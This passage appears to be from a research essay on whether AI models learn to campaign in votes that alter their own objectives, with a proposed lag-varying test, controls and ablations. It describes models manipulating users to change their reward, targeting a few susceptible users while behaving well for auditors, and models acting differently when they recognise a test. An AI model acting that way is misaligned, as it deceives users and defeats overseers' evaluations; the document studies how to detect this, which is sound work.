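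Suppose the developer tries two versions of the assistant in two similar cities for a year. Both versions have a horizon of one day, but one happens to campaign on voting day, and no later vote reverses the result. With a lag of 30 days, the campaigning version loses 6 points and then gains 4 on each of the remaining 335 days. It finishes 1,334 points ahead, so the developer releases it. If W is the number of days in the comparison, its lead is

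4(W − L) − 6

whenever W is greater than L. This is the net gain of an undiscounted agent with a horizon of W days. The developer's patience has replaced the assistant's.

The outcome is different if the two versions each serve half the residents of one city, because a ratings victory then makes the objective easier for both. The version that campaigned finishes 6 points behind. The developer should compare versions side by side within one electorate, or stop the comparison before the effective lag is over. Comparing this year's version with last year's carries the same risk as comparing two cities, because a vote may have changed the objective in between.

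Companies use users' reactions to choose between versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o reached the public that April. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so the company released it. The update flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The episode shows that users' approval can decide a release. It doesn't show that approval favours influence whose benefits come months later, because the trial measured what users liked at the time.

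In the unit tests, larger populations were also more likely to contain a far-sighted outlier for the outer loop to copy. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes saving a version of a coding model every 100 training steps, screening the versions on 19 examples and passing the best to human testers, with experiments on users as a further check. This process provides many versions to select from, although code edits give a model little opportunity to influence later scores.

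Training data can form another outer loop. Users tend to publish the answers that worked, and developers may train the next model on what users publish. Corrêa, Gelberg and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each answer people keep and 0 for each they discard. In their experiments, a small Qwen model solved more than twice as many planning puzzles after five rounds. They warn that nobody writes this reward down, so it may conflict with safety training. In the city, the horizon of such a loop would depend on what the staff keep. A campaign would get credit for its later benefits if they keep all the records from the assistant's best year, but not if they pick out single conversations that residents liked.

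Users do not necessarily favour flattery. In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the ordinary one. But users also choose which AI system gets their feedback. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) models people who choose the system closest to their politics and whose feedback then pulls it closer still. If residents who want accurate answers stop using the assistant, its average rating may rise because they no longer rate it, though they can still vote.

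### A test that varies the lag

A limited search found no published experiment that varies the delay between a vote and its effect on an agent's objective. The closest recent papers study other kinds of delay. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tests agents in simulated businesses, and *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) has agents wait a set number of steps for a payoff. Neither includes a vote, but a test of the voting delay could use methods from both.

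The test could begin with a toy city. On voting day, the agent either answers questions or campaigns. Campaigning loses it 6 points and is certain to succeed, and the easier objective then brings 4 extra points a day for exactly ten days, starting L days after the vote. The prize is therefore 40 points at every lag. (If the run ended on a fixed date instead, a longer lag would leave fewer days under the easier objective, and the agent might stop campaigning only because the prize had shrunk.)

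The experimenter trains new agents at each lag and records how often they campaign. The table shows the net gain from campaigning under four kinds of training. The last column is for training in which the developer runs each version for 100 days in its own copy of the city and keeps the one that scores best.

| Lag | Immediate reward only | 20-day cut-off | γ = 0.9, no cut-off | Selection over 100 days |
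|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | −6 | 34 | 9.4 | 34 |
| 10 days | −6 | 34 | 3.1 | 34 |
| 15 days | −6 | 14 | −0.6 | 34 |
| 18 days | −6 | 2 | −2.1 | 34 |
| 19 days | −6 | −2 | −2.5 | 34 |
| 25 days | −6 | −6 | −4.1 | 34 |
| 40 days | −6 | −6 | −5.6 | 34 |

Agents with the 20-day cut-off should stop campaigning at a lag of 19 days, because a single day under the easier objective does not make up for the loss. The test should therefore use closely spaced lags around the point where the calculation predicts a change.

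The experimenter also needs a control in which the vote has no effect. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) gives two copies of a model the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depend on its answers. Similarly, each control agent in the toy city should get the same changes of objective, on the same days, as a partner whose vote counts. If the experimenter simply ignored the control agents' votes, those agents would spend all their time under the harder objective and might develop different habits for that reason alone. With the changes matched, any difference in how often the two campaign would come from the power to change the result.

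With a language model, the experimenter can also branch a single run. The business simulation in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents* can return to an earlier morning and continue in several ways, with the same history and the same future chance events. In a simulated city, the experimenter could likewise return to the morning of the vote and tell the assistant in one branch that the vote is binding and in the other that it is not.

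The prompt must tell the model how much time is passing, as the delay-of-gratification test does at every step. Testers can then state one lag and apply another. If the model's campaigning follows the stated lag, it is probably reasoning about dates and not just repeating a habit from training. Testers who tell the model to care less about the future still need to measure what it does. Mazyaki and colleagues found that most models did not change their time preference as instructed, and that some, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more steeply when told to focus on it.

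The experimenter should count attempts to steer the vote, whether or not they succeed, including appeals and messages that the assistant schedules before voting day. For small attempts, such as a warm phrase about ratings, reading the probability of each wording directly from the model is better than waiting for the phrase to appear.

Average results can hide manipulation of a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behave well with everyone else. If the city's assistant did the same, an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The experimenter should therefore report results for each group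 of voters separately.

### Reading the results

If agents with a 20-day cut-off still campaign when the lag is 18 days but stop when it is 19, the cut-off works as designed, at least in the toy city. If they stop at 14 days, they are behaving as though they discounted at γ = 0.9, regardless of their settings.

Campaigning at a lag of 25 or 40 days would mean that later rewards are affecting the agent by some other route. The experimenter can look for that route by removing one possible cause at a time. If campaigning stops when nobody selects between versions, the outer loop was the cause. If it stops when training no longer adds an estimate of the rewards after the cut-off, the estimate was the cause. If it continues without either but stops under context swapping, correlation is the likely cause. An agent that still campaigns after all three changes may have learned a goal that extends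 beyond its episodes.

Agents might also campaign equally often whether or not their vote counts. They would then be following a habit, such as flattery, that is unrelated to the prize. The lag would not deter them, and the habit could still sway a real vote. Agents with a cut-off might even campaign against the easier objective, as in the survey example, so the experimenter should record the direction of each attempt.

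The hardest result to interpret is no campaigning at any lag, because the incentive may be hidden or the agents may never have learned how to campaign. The experimenter should therefore include agents with a horizon of 200 days, which ought to campaign at every lag in the table. If they don't, the test cannot detect campaigning.

Even a clear pass would be weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave. In the news simulation, selection increased the change in readers only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, and it reduced the change among less accurate ones. A test on weak agents could therefore miss an incentive that stronger ones would act on. A toy city also leaves out the operator's release decisions, which may depend on a year or more of ratings.

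A capable model may also recognize that it is being tested. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training and selection could favour models that want to be the version a company deploys. Such a model would leave the vote alone in any test that could prevent its deployment. This is an argument, not an experimental finding. Retraining a model until it passes is another outer loop, and it may select for models that recognize the test as readily as for models that ignore the vote. The developer should therefore keep at least one version of the test out of both training and selection.

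The city can continue testing once the assistant is in service by making some questions on each ballot binding and others only advisory. The advisory questions serve as a control, so auditors can check whether the assistant describes the options more favorably when the vote will change its objective.
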